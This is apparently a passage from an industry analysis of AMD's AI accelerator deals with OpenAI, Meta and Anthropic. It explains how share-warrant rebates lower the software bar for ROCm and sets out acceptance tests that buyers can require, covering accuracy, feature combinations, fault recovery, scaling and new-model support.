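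OpenAI and Meta can't count on the full rebate yet. EconoTimes' *AMD Reports Record $13.38 Billion Quarter as Options Trade Nears Expiry* (2026) gives AMD's closing share price on 2 November as $466.84, so it would have to rise another 29% to reach $600. Even if they could use every warrant at the November price, the rebate would be worth only about 82% by SemiAnalysis's reckoning. If Helios disappointed its customers, AMD's shares would probably fall, shrinking the rebate just when OpenAI and Meta needed it to make up for slow software.

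AMD covers the warrants mainly by issuing shares, so the $1,097 million didn't reduce its cash. Its other shareholders bear the cost because they will own a smaller percentage of the company.

The rebate greatly lowers the standard the software has to meet. In the earlier example of a one-gigawatt data center, a customer who pays as much for AMD's equipment as for Nvidia's needs the same output per watt from it. With a 105% rebate, the customer needs only about 28% of Nvidia's output per watt, compared with 31% if the chips were free. OpenAI's and Meta's orders are therefore weak evidence that ROCm is good enough for anyone else.

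Anthropic's order is somewhat better evidence because AMD plans to invest only up to $5 billion in Anthropic, about an eighth of what two gigawatts of Helios might cost, and gets a stake in return.

### What to test before accepting a system

Buyers can protect themselves by making the final payment depend on tests of the delivered machines. The tests should use the ROCm release, serving engine and network cards they plan to use in production. A result from AMD's own engine, ATOM, isn't a good substitute for one from vLLM. In July, ATOM couldn't move KV caches to ordinary memory or disks, spread a model's experts across many GPUs, or parse tool calls, which are an agent's requests to run other programs.

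Accuracy tests need enough questions to distinguish a fault from chance. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance can move a score of 94% by about 1.5 points in either direction. A fall to 80%, like the one SemiAnalysis found on the MI355X at one batch size, would be obvious. A buyer would need about 4,500 questions on each of two systems to detect a fall of one point between them.

Features that work separately can also fail when used together. Five features that can each be on or off give 32 combinations, which is a lot to test for every model. A buyer needs to test only the combinations it will use, including any simpler setup it would fall back on if a feature failed.

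A trial on one rack is unlikely to reveal much about recovery from faults. At the rate in the earlier training example, one fault per 50,000 GPU-hours, the rack's 72 GPUs would have about one fault a month. The buyer should therefore cause some faults on purpose, for instance by stopping a GPU process, disconnecting a network link and switching off a machine. The largest cluster in AMD and Schneider Electric's design has room for about 42 racks, or 3,000 GPUs, which would have about ten faults a week at the same rate. A week's trial on that cluster would also test recovery from unplanned faults.

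If the cluster arrives in stages, the buyer can repeat the tests at each stage and hold back part of the payment until the whole system passes.

The time it takes to support a new model is the hardest thing to test in advance. A buyer and AMD could agree to test the next important open model released after they sign the contract, so AMD can't tune for it beforehand. The buyer should measure the time until the model gives correct answers separately from the time until it runs fast enough to be worth using.

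A frontier lab can run all of these tests itself, while a smaller company may have to ask its cloud or server supplier for the results. The table sets out what to demand for three kinds of work:

| Test | Inference on a few GPUs | Inference across a rack | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Scores match a trusted system at every batch size in use | The same, for every planned layout of GPUs and number format | Errors fall at the same rate as on a trusted system, and repeated steps give the same results |
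| Features working together | Four-bit weights, speculative decoding and cache storage outside the GPU | These features plus separate prefill and wide expert parallelism | The chosen number format, overlapping communication, checkpoints and fault checks |
| Recovery from faults | A crashed server restarts and gives correct answers | The service continues when a GPU or network link fails | The job restarts from a checkpoint within an agreed time and excludes the faulty machine |
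| Scaling at the purchased size | Speed and delay with every server in use | Tokens per second on every rack, with the buyer's own requests and limits on delay | Average speed on all the GPUs over at least a week, including time lost to restarts |
| Support for a new model | Days until it works in the standard engine, and days until it reaches the agreed speed | The same, with the model spread across the rack | Days until a model that AMD hasn't tuned trains correctly at the agreed speed |
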